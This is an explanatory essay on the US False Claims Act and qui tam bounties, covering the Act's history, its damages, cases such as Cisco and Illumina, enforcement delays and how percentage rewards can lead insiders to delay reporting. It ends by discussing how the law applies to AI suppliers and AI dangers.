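# Recovery and Prevention in Rewards for Insider Disclosure: From the False Claims Act to AI Failures

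## How a qui tam suit turns inside knowledge into repayment

The False Claims Act is a United States federal law under which anyone who knowingly defrauds the government owes it a multiple of what it lost. Congress passed the Act during the Civil War to fight fraud in war supplies. Today most of the money it brings in comes from health care. The Justice Department can sue under the Act, and so can a private person. The department's *FCA Primer* (2011) calls a private person's suit on the government's behalf a qui tam action, and the person who brings it the relator. Relators are often employees of the company they sue. If they win, they keep part of the money. That share is a bounty, meaning money the law promises to a person whose information leads to a specified result, in this case a recovery.

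*Qui Tam* (Doyle 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the idea to a decree of 695 in which King Wihtred of Kent promised half the fine to anyone who informed on a freeman working on the Sabbath. The name is short for a Latin phrase describing someone who sues for both the king and himself. English statutes of the fourteenth to sixteenth centuries made wide use of such rewards, and some people became professional informers, using forgotten laws to threaten suits unless their targets paid them. The jurist Edward Coke ranked these men among the "viperous vermin". Congress accepted the risk of such abuses because it doubted that officials could find enough fraud by themselves, and in 1986, with defense contractors much in mind, it raised the rewards.

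### The course of a suit

Suppose that a billing manager at a medical supplier discovers that her employer has overcharged Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, by $10 million. The supplier is liable if it knew that its claims were false and if the falsehood was material, meaning capable of influencing whether the government paid. Doyle explains that a company also counts as having known if it deliberately looked away or recklessly disregarded the truth. The Act also covers companies that conceal or evade debts to the government, such as customs duties, but it does not cover tax fraud.

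The manager can sue even if she has lost nothing herself. Her lawyer files a complaint under seal in federal court, and she gives the Justice Department all the material evidence she has. The seal keeps the complaint secret while the government investigates, so the supplier normally does not know that anyone has sued. The Department has 60 days to investigate, or longer if a judge grants extensions for good cause, and during that time it can compel the supplier to produce documents and testimony.

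The Department then decides whether to intervene, which means taking over the relator's case. If it declines, the relator may continue alone, and the refusal does not mean that the claim is bad. Ronald Streck sued the drug maker Eli Lilly in 2014 over rebates that it owed to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The Department declined the case in 2018, and Streck continued without it. *WMHW Secures Victory; U.S. Supreme Court Denies Eli Lilly's Petition for Certiorari* (2026), a press release from Streck's law firm, Walden Macht Haran & Williams, reports that a jury found for him in 2022 and that the Supreme Court refused to hear Lilly's appeal in May 2026, which made a judgment of more than $220 million final.

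Every suit ends in a dismissal, a settlement or a judgment. If the suit is dismissed, the relator gets nothing. If she litigated without the government and the court finds her claim clearly frivolous or vexatious, the court can also make her pay the defendant's legal fees, though courts rarely do this.

Congress added rules to curb the old practice of informing as a business. A relator cannot sue over a fraud that another relator has already taken to court, and nobody can base a suit on information that is already public unless she was an original source of it. A court can reduce the share of a relator who planned the fraud, and a relator convicted of a crime for her part in it gets no share. The Act also requires an employer who punishes someone for a qui tam suit, or for other efforts to stop a violation, to give her the job back with double the lost pay. This protection covers even a person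 who never sues and only tries to stop the fraud from inside.

### What the defendant pays and who keeps it

The court awards the government three times its loss, known as treble damages, plus a penalty for each false claim. The statute sets that penalty at $5,000 to $10,000, adjusted for inflation. A company may owe only double damages if it reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it, before any proceeding has begun, and then cooperates fully. The relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds if the government intervenes, depending on how much she contributed, and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. If the government intervenes but her case rests mainly on public information, her share is at most 10 percent. The losing defendant also pays her legal fees.

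For the medical supplier, a loss of $10 million becomes treble damages of $30 million. If the government intervenes and the court sets the manager's share at 20 percent, she receives $6 million and the Treasury keeps $24 million, which is $14 million more than it lost. If the government declines and the court awards her 30 percent, she receives $9 million and the Treasury keeps $21 million. These sums leave out penalties. If the supplier sent 1,000 false invoices and the court imposes a penalty of $8,000 for each, the supplier owes another $8 million, and the manager receives her percentage of that too.

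The government can afford to reward relators generously because courts multiply the damages. If the loss is *L*, the court's multiple is *m* and the relator's share is *s*, the Treasury keeps *mL*(1 − *s*). That is between 2.1 and 2.55 times the loss with treble damages, and still 1.4 times the loss with double damages and the highest share. When the defendant pays a judgment in full, the reward therefore comes entirely from the amount above the government's loss. Settlements don't guarantee this, since the two sides can agree on any sum, and the formula leaves out the cost of the investigation and the years the government went without the money.

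Penalties under the False Claims Act can far exceed the damages. In March 2025 a federal judge in New Jersey ordered Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, to pay more than $1.6 billion over its marketing of two HIV drugs. Bloomberg Government's *Janssen Liability Increased to $1.6 Billion in Drug Fraud Suit* (2025) reports that the jury found $120 million in federal damages, which tripled to $360 million, and that the judge added $8,000 for each of 159,574 false claims, or about $1.28 billion. The total is more than thirteen times what the government lost. A penalty also does not require a loss. Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit, CVS Take Aim at Big False Claims Act Judgments* (2025) describes a $165 million penalty that CVS Health is contesting, although the jury found no damages against it. The Act's sanctions therefore go well beyond repaying the government's losses, and part of their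 purpose is to punish.

### The record year of 2025

The Department of Justice's January 2026 press release, *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, reports the highest annual total in the Act's history. Over $5.3 billion of the total for the year ending September 30, 2025, came from qui tam suits. Health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion of the same total. Relators filed 1,297 new suits, up from the previous record of 980 a year earlier.

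The longer series in the Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics* shows that relators now start most cases under the Act. In fiscal 1987, just after Congress raised the rewards, they filed 31 suits, while the government opened 340 matters without them. By 2025 relators were filing more than three suits for every matter the government opened without them. Over the whole period, qui tam cases produced about $61 billion of the $85.7 billion in settlements and judgments, and relators received nearly $10 billion in awards.

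Not all of these relators are insiders. TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, a review by a group that campaigns for whistleblowers, found that almost all of the growth in new suits came from outside health care and defense. The Justice Department appears to attribute the rise to "data miners", outsiders who use AI to search public records for signs of fraud. The number of suits is therefore a poor measure of how many employees came forward.

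The reported totals include money the Treasury has not received, because they count settlements and judgments that defendants have agreed or been ordered to pay. Cases that the government had declined contributed $2.29 billion to the 2025 total, nearly twice the previous record, but TAF Coalition points out that much of this consists of judgments on appeal. These include the Janssen judgment and a $290 million judgment against CVS Caremark. Without those two, the year's total falls to about $5 billion. The relators' awards also reflect this gap, because relators get a percentage only of what the government collects. In 2025 they received about $330 million, or 6.2 percent of the qui tam total, compared with about 16 percent over the whole period since 1986.

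Janssen has appealed and may never pay the full amount. According to Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award* (2026), the company argues that its marketing cannot have been material, because the government kept paying for the drugs after learning of the allegations, and that the penalties are unconstitutionally excessive. The government has agreed with the company on one point, telling the appeals court that the trial judge wrongly instructed the jury on what made a claim false. The court heard the case in March 2026 and has since referred it to mediation.

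Janssen also argues that the Constitution does not allow private persons to sue for the government. If the Supreme Court agreed, the system would end. In 2024, a federal judge in Florida accepted a version of this argument, holding that relators exercise the powers of federal officers without a proper appointment. National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* reports that the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court above her, reversed that ruling on September 1, 2026. The judges reasoned that relators hold no continuing office because their role lasts for a single case and they earn one payment, only if they win. The judges sent two other constitutional objections back to the Florida court, and at least three Supreme Court justices have also voiced doubts. For now, relators are still suing, with over 780 new cases by just past the middle of fiscal 2026.

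### Harm that money can repair, and harm that it cannot

Few harms are easier for a court to repair than money lost to fraud. Investigators can count the loss invoice by invoice. Money is also interchangeable, so if Medicare loses $10 million and gets it back with something extra for the delay, its officials can buy the care they could have bought before. And the government will still exist to be repaid after the fraud ends. A system that acts years late can work well under these conditions, and Congress plainly expected delays, since the Act allows some suits up to ten years after the violation.

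Even here, repayment is an incomplete remedy. Undetected fraud is not repaid, and TAF Coalition calculates that the qui tam total for 2025, including uncollected judgments, equals about 0.076 percent of federal spending that year. Some false invoices also involve harm that the damages do not measure. If a surgeon bills Medicare $20,000 for an operation that the patient did not need, the Act makes him owe $60,000 plus a penalty. Medicare ends up better off than before, but the patient has still had the operation and receives none of the proceeds.

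Irreversible harm, such as death, is harm that no later payment or repair can undo. Courts award money for deaths, but it goes to survivors and does not restore what was lost. The False Claims Act covers such harm only when it accompanies a false claim on public money. Doyle cites a 2019 case against the chemical company BASF, in which a federal appeals court held that a company's duty to tell regulators about a substantial chemical risk is not an obligation to hand over property, so breaching that duty does not by itself create liability under the Act. He also cites a 2021 ruling that the Act's protection against retaliation covers employees who object to suspected false claims, but not those who object to unethical conduct in general. An employee who knows of a grave danger but of no fraud therefore has no grounds to sue under the Act and no protection from retaliation under it.

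After-the-fact enforcement means sanctions that follow a violation or a harm. Prevention means any effect that stops a harm before it occurs, whether because a would-be wrongdoer fears the sanction, a warning arrives in time, or someone with authority orders a halt. After-the-fact enforcement can also prevent harm. A judgment over an old fraud may deter other companies from committing fraud, and the Department of Justice says its health care cases protect patients from harmful treatment as well as restore funds.

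An insider who brings a qui tam suit is paid out of the money recovered, so the reward depends on a loss that money can repay. Repayment cannot restore the lives lost when a dam bursts, and the same would be true of an AI failure that killed people before anyone could intervene. It is unclear what a system that pays insiders this way can offer in such cases.

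## What must have happened before a bounty can be paid

A relator can receive a bounty only if someone made a false claim on public money and the government collected money because of it. Doyle lists seven kinds of conduct that the False Claims Act prohibits, from submitting a false bill to buying public property from an official who has no right to sell it. All seven concern the government's money or property, and none requires that anyone be hurt.

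Requiring a false claim leaves out grave dangers that don't involve one, but it also allows a suit before any harm occurs, because a company often bills for a dangerous product long before it hurts anyone.

### How a false statement about safety becomes a false claim

The simplest false claim is a bill for goods that the seller never delivered. A claim can also be false when the seller delivers the goods at the agreed price but misstates their compliance with a requirement, which is called false certification. Some sellers do this explicitly, by signing a false statement that the product meets a safety standard. Others do it implicitly, by not disclosing a known defect when they bill for a product that the buyer expects to be secure.

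The law firm Crowell & Moring describes a case that shows how early such a claim can arise. In January 2021 a company told the Department of Defense that it had not run certain required tests on relays, which are electrically operated switches, and on their sockets. After an investigation, the Justice Department alleged that a supplier, DRI, had billed for military-grade parts while knowing that they did not meet that grade's testing requirements. If so, each invoice was false on the day DRI sent it, even if the relays went on to work for decades. An insider who knew about the missing tests would therefore not have needed to wait for a relay to fail.

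Even if no relay ever fails, the government has lost money, because it paid for tested parts and received untested ones, which are worth less. It can claim the difference as well as the penalties, which do not depend on a loss.

### Cisco's surveillance software

In 2007 Cisco, which makes networking equipment, bought a company whose software let customers manage many surveillance cameras from a central server. Cisco sold its own version as Video Surveillance Manager. James Glenn, a security specialist at a Danish distributor of Cisco products, tested the software in October 2008 and found what he considered severe flaws. He alleged that someone with access to a single camera could watch or delete every video feed, collect other users' passwords and become a permanent administrator without leaving a trace.

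Glenn told his supervisor and sent Cisco a detailed report with screenshots. By his account, a Cisco manager eventually told him there was "no quick fix". His employer dismissed him in March 2009, citing economic reasons, but he believed the real reason was his report. In September 2010, after confirming that the flaws remained, he had a relative call the FBI about the software's use at Los Angeles International Airport. He filed a qui tam suit in May 2011. Phillips & Cohen (2019), the law firm that represented him, quotes him as saying he sued to alert the government and get the problem fixed.

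He described what an intruder could do, such as switching off all the cameras at an airport, but did not claim that anyone had broken in. He argued that security software with these flaws was worthless to the agencies that bought it. He also argued that federal rules barred agencies from buying software that failed certain security standards, and that Cisco knew its product failed them. If either argument was right, every bill for the software was a false claim.

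The case became public when it settled on July 31, 2019. Menn (2019), reporting for Reuters, called it the first payout under the Act over a failure to meet cybersecurity standards. Cisco agreed to pay $8.6 million, with $2.6 million going to the federal government and up to $6 million to state and local buyers in states with their own false claims acts. Glenn's share was 20 percent.

In the *Settlement Agreement* (2019) published by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), the states contended that Cisco knew of the vulnerabilities by May 2008, months before Glenn wrote to the company. They also contended that bills for the software were false until Cisco published a security advisory in July 2013. Cisco acknowledged in the advisory that an attacker might gain "full administrative privileges on the system", as quoted in ITPro's *Cisco pays out $8.6m in damages over faulty government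 software*. Cisco neither admitted nor denied liability in the agreement, and it contended that a guide it issued in February 2009 had already addressed the vulnerabilities.

In its statement on the settlement, Cisco described the payment as, in effect, a partial refund. The company said that sales of the older versions had ended by September 2014 and that there was no evidence of a breach of any customer's security, though Glenn had warned that an intruder could get in without leaving a record. The states did not need to prove a breach to be paid. They also kept the right to pursue Cisco separately for any personal injury or property damage.

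### Illumina's gene sequencers

The Justice Department took the same position more explicitly in a case against Illumina, a California company that makes machines for reading genetic material. Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director who had worked on products already on the market, sued on September 8, 2023. In a July 2025 press release, *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the Department alleged that Illumina had sold federal agencies machines with vulnerable software for more than seven years, without an adequate program for finding and fixing the weaknesses. It also alleged that Illumina had falsely claimed to follow international and federal cybersecurity standards. Glenn's case, by contrast, rested largely on Cisco's silence about a known flaw.

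In its *Settlement Agreement* with Illumina and Lenore, the Department of Justice contended that the claims were false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred". Foley & Lardner's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight DOJ's Enforcement Priorities* notes that nobody had alleged a breach in this case or in other recent cybersecurity settlements under the Act. Illumina denied the allegations and paid $9.8 million plus interest. The agreement counts $4.3 million of this as restitution. Lenore received $1.9 million.

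This is now a regular line of enforcement. In January 2026 Brenna Jenny, the Justice Department official who oversees cases under the Act, said that cyber-fraud cases are "not about data breaches" but are "premised on misrepresentations". Akin's *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms 'Significant Upward Trajectory'* (2026) reports her remarks and lists nine cyber-fraud settlements in the previous year, worth $52 million in total. According to Covington (2026), that was triple the amount from the year before. The $52 million was still less than 1 percent of the record total recovered under the Act in the same year.

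Both companies settled, so no court decided whether their bills were false. The cases show what the government is willing to argue and what two large companies were willing to pay to settle, but not whether a judge would accept the government's argument.

### A risk the law reaches early and acts on late

According to the states, Cisco was making false claims from its first sale after May 2008. An insider could in principle have sued at that point, before any intruder had accessed a camera. So the False Claims Act can apply to a risk before it causes harm.

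Cisco published its advisory more than two years after Glenn sued, and it stopped selling the older versions more than a year after that. By then, nearly six years had passed since Glenn's report. The settlement came almost eleven years after the report. Any hacker who found the same flaws in the meantime could have used them.

The suit may have hastened the advisory. Glenn gave the government a technical report and a disk demonstrating the flaws, and the advisory came while the government was investigating. But Cisco does not credit the suit in its statement with any change to the product, and a company can discover or act on a flaw for many other reasons, so the timing does not show whether the suit made a difference.

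In Illumina's case, most of the delay came before the suit. Agencies had been buying the machines at issue since February 2016, but nobody sued until September 2023. The period covered by the settlement ends on September 28, 2023, 20 days after Lenore filed, and the case settled less than two years later.

A settlement also does not have to make anything safer. Illumina's agreement requires it to pay and to keep the costs of the case out of its federal contracts, but not to repair the machines it had already sold. Illumina may have repaired them anyway, and federal agencies have other ways to require repairs. But the government's remedy under the Act itself is money, and a relator can collect her whole bounty while the defective product is still in use.

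The sums also depend little on the danger. Damages under the Act start from what the government lost on the purchase, which depends on the product's price. Glenn warned that intruders could disable an airport's security, yet Cisco said the sales at issue were well under a hundredth of 1 percent of its total sales. If the software had been just as dangerous but cost twice as much, the government's loss and Glenn's reward would probably have been larger.

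### Whether every broken contract becomes a fraud

Government contracts contain many requirements, and few suppliers always meet all of them. Critics of the false certification theory object that it turns each shortfall into fraud, with treble damages and a penalty for every invoice, when the government could have used the ordinary remedies for breach of contract.

A misstatement must be both knowing and material to create liability under the False Claims Act. Mondaq's *The Expanding False Claims Act* traces this framework to the Supreme Court's *Escobar* decision, under which a contractor may be liable if it knowingly misrepresents compliance with requirements that are material to the government's decision to pay. A supplier that delivers late and says so has broken its contract but has deceived nobody. A supplier that makes an honest mistake about a test result is also not liable under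 the Act, unless the supplier was reckless.

These limits answer the objection in principle, but a company deciding whether to risk a trial may still settle a weak case against it to avoid the chance of treble damages. Cisco attributed its settlement to changing standards, saying that what had once seemed reasonable was no longer enough. The states said Cisco had known about the vulnerabilities for years. Because the case settled, neither account was tested at trial.

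The materiality requirement can also work against safety. A supplier of a dangerous product could argue, as Janssen does about its marketing, that a false statement cannot have mattered if officials learned of the problem and kept paying. An agency that depends more on a product is more likely to keep buying it despite a warning, which may make it harder for a relator to show that the false statement mattered.

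### An AI supplier that misreports its safety tests

This reasoning also applies beyond relays and cameras. Suppose a company sells the Department of Veterans Affairs an AI system that summarizes patients' records, for $1 million a month. The contract requires the company to measure how often the system leaves out a drug allergy and report the result. The company's engineers find that this happens in 3 percent of summaries, but its managers report 0.1 percent. If the error rate is material to the department's decision to pay, the first invoice is a false claim, and an engineer who knows the true figure can sue before any patient receives the wrong drug.

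The government could bring such a case without stretching its existing theories far. Recent enforcement has addressed statements about testing and product specifications, according to the law firm K&L Gates (2026, on Mondaq). The market is also growing, with the potential value of federal AI contracts rising from about $356 million in fiscal 2022 to $4.6 billion in fiscal 2023, according to NYU's *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (2025).

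The engineer's reward would depend on how much the government was billed. If the government had paid for six months and a court found the system worth half its price, the loss would be $3 million and treble damages would be $9 million. With a 20 percent share, she would receive $1.8 million, excluding penalties. Her reward would not depend on the number of patients at risk, so she would receive the same amount if the Department paid the same price to use the system in ten times as many hospitals.

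A company can also be liable without billing the government itself. Cisco sold mainly through distributors, and the Justice Department alleged that Illumina had submitted false claims or caused others to submit them. An AI developer that gives false test results to a reseller could therefore be liable when the reseller bills an agency.

A supplier's contract determines how much it must promise. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, has been drafting a standard clause for AI. McGuireWoods (2026) reports that the draft covers disclosure, security and performance, and would go into all GSA contracts for AI capabilities. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to Veterans Affairs. Under the draft, the company would certify that the large AI provider behind its product complies with every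 provision, although it has no power to negotiate with that provider. The knowledge requirement should protect the company if it honestly did not know of a violation, but would not if it deliberately avoided finding out.

The clause was still in development in June 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026). If GSA adopts it, sellers will make more promises about their AI systems, and insiders will have grounds to sue over more of the ways those systems could be dangerous. The draft would also license the government to use the system for any lawful purpose, which would override some of a vendor's safety policies, and a vendor could hardly be accused of fraud for allowing a use its contract required.

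### Dangers that are lawful

Suppose that a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, finds in testing that its newest model can help an amateur produce a dangerous virus. It keeps the model for internal use but protects it so poorly that an outsider could steal it. Assume that no law forbids this and that the company has made no false statements to the government and has not billed it for the model. An engineer who knows all this has no qui tam suit because there is no false claim, even though the possible harm is far greater than that from a missed allergy.

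If the company held a federal contract for some other product, the engineer would still have to show that the company misstated something material to payment under that contract, such as a promise to test all its models or to secure them against theft. If the contract contained no such promise, the Act would not cover the danger.

The Act may not cover a danger that the seller has disclosed, because whether a claim is false depends on what the seller has told the buyer. If a developer discloses the bad test results and an agency buys the model anyway, the agency has not been deceived, even though disclosure may not make the model any safer. In their settlement with Cisco, the states treated bills as false only until the 2013 advisory, although Cisco kept selling older versions of the software until September 2014. The advisory was still valuable because buyers who read it could upgrade.

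Agencies could bring some of these dangers within the Act by making safety tests and security a condition of payment, but this would bind only companies that want to sell to the government. To cover other developers, lawmakers would need another approach, such as a statute that protects people who report dangers that break no law, or a bounty triggered by risk.

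## The years between a fraud and its recovery

Even when the False Claims Act covers a danger, years usually pass between the first false claim and the payment. Some of that time passes before anyone sues, some while the complaint is under seal, and the rest after it is unsealed.

A suit against PeopleSoft, a business software company, went through all of these stages. James Hicks, an employee, alleged that the company had hidden discounts from the government and overcharged it by at least $7.15 million in 1997. He said he had warned a manager, who told him to do nothing. PeopleSoft dismissed him in January 2000, and he sued in March 2003. The Justice Department intervened in April 2006, and the company settled that October for $98.5 million. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) give these dates for the case, one of the examples in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, their study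 of more than 5,000 qui tam suits. Hicks sued more than five years after the alleged overcharging, the Department took another three years to intervene, and the company settled six months later.

### How long each stage takes

The Justice Department's records of qui tam cases begin when a relator contacts it, so they do not show how long the fraud had already been going on. Settlements give a rough idea. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes settlements from the first half of 2026, often with the years of the alleged misconduct. Across 19 of them with a stated starting date, the median time from the start of the alleged misconduct to settlement was about eight years. The times ranged from under four years, for a children's day-treatment program that allegedly billed Medicaid for lunch breaks, to about fifteen, for a surgical hospital that allegedly made improper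 payments to a group of doctors who referred patients to it.

Not all of these were qui tam cases, and some of the companies reported themselves, so the figure is only a guide. It also does not show how long any insider knew, because the gap is the same whether nobody noticed the fraud for five years or a billing manager watched it the whole time.

Records are better for the time after filing. *Information on False Claims Act Litigation* (2006), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, covers 2,490 qui tam cases that closed between fiscal 1987 and 2005. Cases in which the Department intervened took a median of 38 months, with a range of 4 to 187 months (more than fifteen years). *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis 2023) found a median of 964 days, or about 2.6 years, for health care suits, in a sample that also includes suits that the Department declined or that recovered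 nothing.

More recent cases have taken longer to resolve. Mayrell, Windom and Friedman (2022) analyzed Justice Department records in *What New Data On FCA Enforcement Tells Us*, written for the law firm Kramer Levin. The median time from filing to resolution rose from 2.8 years for cases resolved in the first year of the first Trump administration to 3.3 years for those resolved in the first eight months of the Biden administration (through September 2021).

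The seal accounts for much of this time. The statute sets it at 60 days, but Mayrell found in *Digging Into FCA Stats* that it typically lasted a little under two years in cases resolved between January 2009 and June 2020. About 41 percent of cases were under seal for more than two years, and 12 percent for more than four. More than a quarter ended under seal or within a month of unsealing. Of the others, half ended within a year of unsealing, but 12 percent went on for more than four years. Dey and colleagues report a similar pattern for suits filed between 1994 and 2012, which spent about two years under seal and then 1.3 years in litigation.

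These figures leave out cases that were still open when the Department released its data. Slow cases are the most likely to be missing, so the true delays are probably longer.

The Kramer Levin figures also stop in 2021, and the workload has grown since then. Relators filed 660 new suits in fiscal 2022, about half the record set in fiscal 2025, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes commentary by law firms. The Justice Department has also lost staff, a loss that Mintz's *False Claims Act Statistical Year in Review* describes as a significant strain on those who remain. Gibson Dunn reports that the Department is now fast-tracking suits about fraud on benefits programs that states run with federal money. Unless the Department hires more lawyers, other suits may have to wait longer.

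Some of the delay is useful. In Mayrell's data, the Department eventually intervened in 26 percent of cases that were in their first year under seal, but in nearly half of those that reached a third year. About 90 percent of the cases in which it intervened ended with a payment to the government, compared with 10 percent of those it declined. The higher intervention rate in older cases may partly be because the Department spends longer on cases that already look strong. But even a strong case needs documents and witnesses, and 60 days is rarely enough to collect them.

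### Eighteen extensions in one case

The defendant usually doesn't know about the government's requests to extend the seal, so nobody is there to oppose them.

James Aldridge worked for Corporate Management, Inc., which ran a hospital. In May 2007, he filed a suit over Medicare fraud. The government asked for 18 extensions and did not intervene until September 2015. After a nine-week trial, a jury found damages of about $10.9 million, which the judge tripled to more than $32 million. By then, according to JD Supra, thirteen years had passed since Aldridge filed.

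In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called the government's delay "inexcusable" and blamed the trial judge for approving "increasingly rote" requests, as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Opposing Endless Extensions of the 60-Day Seal Period in False Claims Act Cases*. The judges did not dismiss the case, but a majority held that the government's claims, about luxury cars and salaries for work that executives had not done, were different from Aldridge's. The government therefore could not count them as filed in 2007. The Act normally allows claims going back six years, so the government lost everything from before September 2009, more than half of the judgment.

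The delay in this case hurt even the Act's basic purpose of getting money back, since a government that waits too long can lose the right to be repaid.

### When it pays an insider to wait

The Act also gives insiders a reason to delay. A relator's bounty is a share of the recovery, so it grows with each false invoice. But if she waits, a colleague may sue first, and what Doyle calls the first-to-file bar normally leaves the second insider with nothing. Leder-Luis labels these two pressures "greater damages" and "priority race" on a poster about his research.

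A simple model can illustrate how these pressures balance. Suppose that the medical supplier from the earlier example overcharges Medicare by $2.5 million a year, at an even rate. If the billing manager would receive 20 percent of treble damages, each year of waiting adds $1.5 million to her bounty. Call this yearly addition *k*. Let *r* be the rate at which she discounts money that arrives later, and let λ be the rate at which a rival files. If she is certain to win, her expected bounty from filing after *t* years, in today's money, is

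*kt* × e^(−(*r* + λ)*t*)

The first part, *kt*, is the bounty she has built up. The second part shrinks it to account for the wait and for the chance that someone else has already sued. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as the bounty grows faster than the second part shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − (*r* + λ)*t* = 0, so the best time to file is

*t* = 1/(*r* + λ)

With a discount rate of 5 percent and a rival filing rate of 20 percent a year, the manager does best to wait 1/(0.05 + 0.20), or four years. If the rival filing rate is 95 percent, she does best to wait one year. These rates are continuous, so at 95 percent a rival has about a 61 percent chance of filing within the first year.

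Now suppose the supplier's practice also endangers patients, and irreversible harm occurs at a rate of 5 percent a year. The chance that the harm happens within *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.05*t*). The table uses the 20 percent rival rate.

| Years before the manager files | Bounty if no rival files first | Expected bounty in today's money | Chance that irreversible harm comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
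| 1 | $1.5 million | $1.17 million | 5% |
| 2 | $3.0 million | $1.82 million | 10% |
| 4 | $6.0 million | $2.21 million | 18% |
| 6 | $9.0 million | $2.01 million | 26% |

If the manager sues at the best time for her, there is an 18 percent chance that a patient suffers irreversible harm first. Her calculation leaves out this risk because the Act does not pay her for preventing harm. The numbers are invented and real frauds rarely grow at a steady rate, so the model shows only the direction of the incentive.

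The relator's percentage, *k*, does not affect the best time to file. Doubling it would double the value of filing in every year, so the best year would stay the same.

That changes if suing has a fixed cost, such as lost future earnings. If the cost is *C*, the best time to sue becomes 1/(*r* + λ) + *C*/*k*. A manager who expects to lose $1.5 million would wait five years instead of four. Doubling her percentage would cut the extra wait from a year to six months. So a higher percentage can make an insider come forward sooner, even though the growth of the bounty rewards waiting.

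The number of people who know about the fraud matters more. The system rewards an insider most for keeping the fraud secret when nobody else knows about it. In that case λ is zero, and the formula gives a wait of twenty years. The six-year limit on claims would normally stop the bounty growing long before that, but six years is still a long time to leave patients in danger.

But the manager loses little by filing somewhat early. If she sues after two years, her expected bounty is still 82 percent of its maximum. Even mild guilt or fear of blame could outweigh the difference.

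Leder-Luis identifies another source of delay, which affects even insiders who want to sue at once. In his model, a relator and her lawyer sue only if their expected share of the recovery exceeds their costs. Suppose a fraud costs the government $250,000 a year, the relator's share is 20 percent of treble damages, and she has a one-in-three chance of winning. Each year of fraud then adds $50,000 to her expected reward. If suing would cost her and her lawyer $150,000, they need three years of fraud to break even. Leder-Luis calls the relator's compensation "purely retrospective" because it depends on what the government has already lost. A small fraud may therefore never justify a suit, although stopping it could save the government far more than it has lost so far.

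### The case against percentage bounties

In *Whistle Blowing*, Depoorter and De Mot (2004) make a broader version of this criticism. In their economic model of the False Claims Act, tying rewards to recovery creates a perverse incentive, so frauds do not end at the best time for society. They accept that a race among whistleblowers would reduce the problem but argue that it cannot remove it, because the fear of stigma and of losing future jobs holds back rivals too. In the formula above, these fears lower λ, which makes waiting safer for everyone who knows about the fraud.

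The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, has objected to the bounties on other grounds. In *Preventing Government Overpayments to Qui Tam Plaintiffs*, published by the Chamber's legal reform institute, Hutt and Dolinsky (2011) argue that the government pays relators more than it needs to. Their main example is a former drug company employee who received $96 million and said she had acted out of concern for patients. They propose capping each award at $15 million. They also argue that bounties undermine companies' own reporting systems, and would allow only 10 percent to a relator who sued without first using those systems.

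The proposed $15 million limit on bounties could bring the largest cases forward. With a 20 percent share of treble damages, a bounty would reach the limit when the loss reached $25 million, and the insider would gain nothing by waiting longer. Requiring employees to report internally first could stop a fraud quickly if the company acted on the report, but would add to the delay if it didn't.

Dey and colleagues read the court documents in suits by employees and found that most firms had ignored the employee's concern. Firms opened an internal investigation in only 6 percent of cases, tried to cover up the problem in 10 percent, and fired the employee in more than a third. These are the employees' own accounts, and employees whose companies fixed the problem had less reason to sue, so the figures do not show how companies respond to internal reports in general.

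### What pushes insiders to come forward sooner

The Act discourages waiting mainly through its first-to-file bar. The bar puts the most pressure on insiders when many people can see the fraud, as in a hospital where dozens of clerks handle the bills. Outsiders who search public billing data for fraud add to the pressure, but only if the fraud leaves a trace in that data. A falsified safety test may be visible to just a few engineers, which would weaken the pressure to file early.

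An insider may also fear that she will share the blame. The longer she knowingly processes false bills, the more she looks like a participant, and a participant could lose her bounty. This fear can lead her to report sooner, but it can also keep her from ever reporting once she is deeply involved.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets in the United States, penalizes delay more directly. Its whistleblower program pays 10 to 30 percent of the money the SEC collects in a case. Under Rule 21F-6, the SEC can lower the percentage if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably. It considers whether she knew the facts but took no reasonable steps to report or prevent the violation, whether she came forward only after learning of an investigation, and whether she had a legitimate reason to wait.

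The False Claims Act has no such rule. It ties the relator's share to her contribution to the case. Helms and Sawyer (2026) point out in *A False Claims Act Timeline* that neither the statute nor the Justice Department's manual lists the factors to consider. The Department's 1996 guidelines do count substantial delay against a relator and give her credit if her complaint warned of a significant safety issue. But in an ordinary case in which the government intervenes, these factors can only move her share between 15 and 25 percent.

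That range may be too narrow to change an insider's decision. Suppose the billing manager would receive the highest share if she filed after one year, but only the lowest if she filed after four. At the rates used in the table, her expected bounty would be $1.46 million if she filed early and $1.66 million if she filed late, so she would still do better to wait. With the SEC's range of 10 to 30 percent, she could expect $1.75 million for filing early and only $1.10 million for filing late. A penalty for delay can therefore work, but only if it is large compared with what the insider gains by waiting.

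### Whether relators really wait

It is hard to tell how often relators deliberately let a fraud grow. Court records give the date of a suit but seldom show when the relator had enough evidence to bring it, and few people would admit to waiting for a larger reward.

Some evidence suggests that insiders also delay for reasons other than a larger bounty. Betty Bill, who accused a road builder of inflating its bills, reported the fraud to the Illinois transportation department in July 1999 but did not sue until May 2001. She was hardly keeping the fraud secret to increase her bounty, since she had already told a public agency. Hicks filed more than three years after PeopleSoft dismissed him. He may have been waiting for a larger bounty, or looking for another job or a lawyer who would take the case.

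In November 2015 the SEC awarded more than $325,000 to a former employee of an investment firm and said the award could have been higher if the whistleblower had not waited until after leaving the firm to report. Some insiders do delay, though someone who waits to leave a job may be afraid of retaliation and not thinking about the reward at all.

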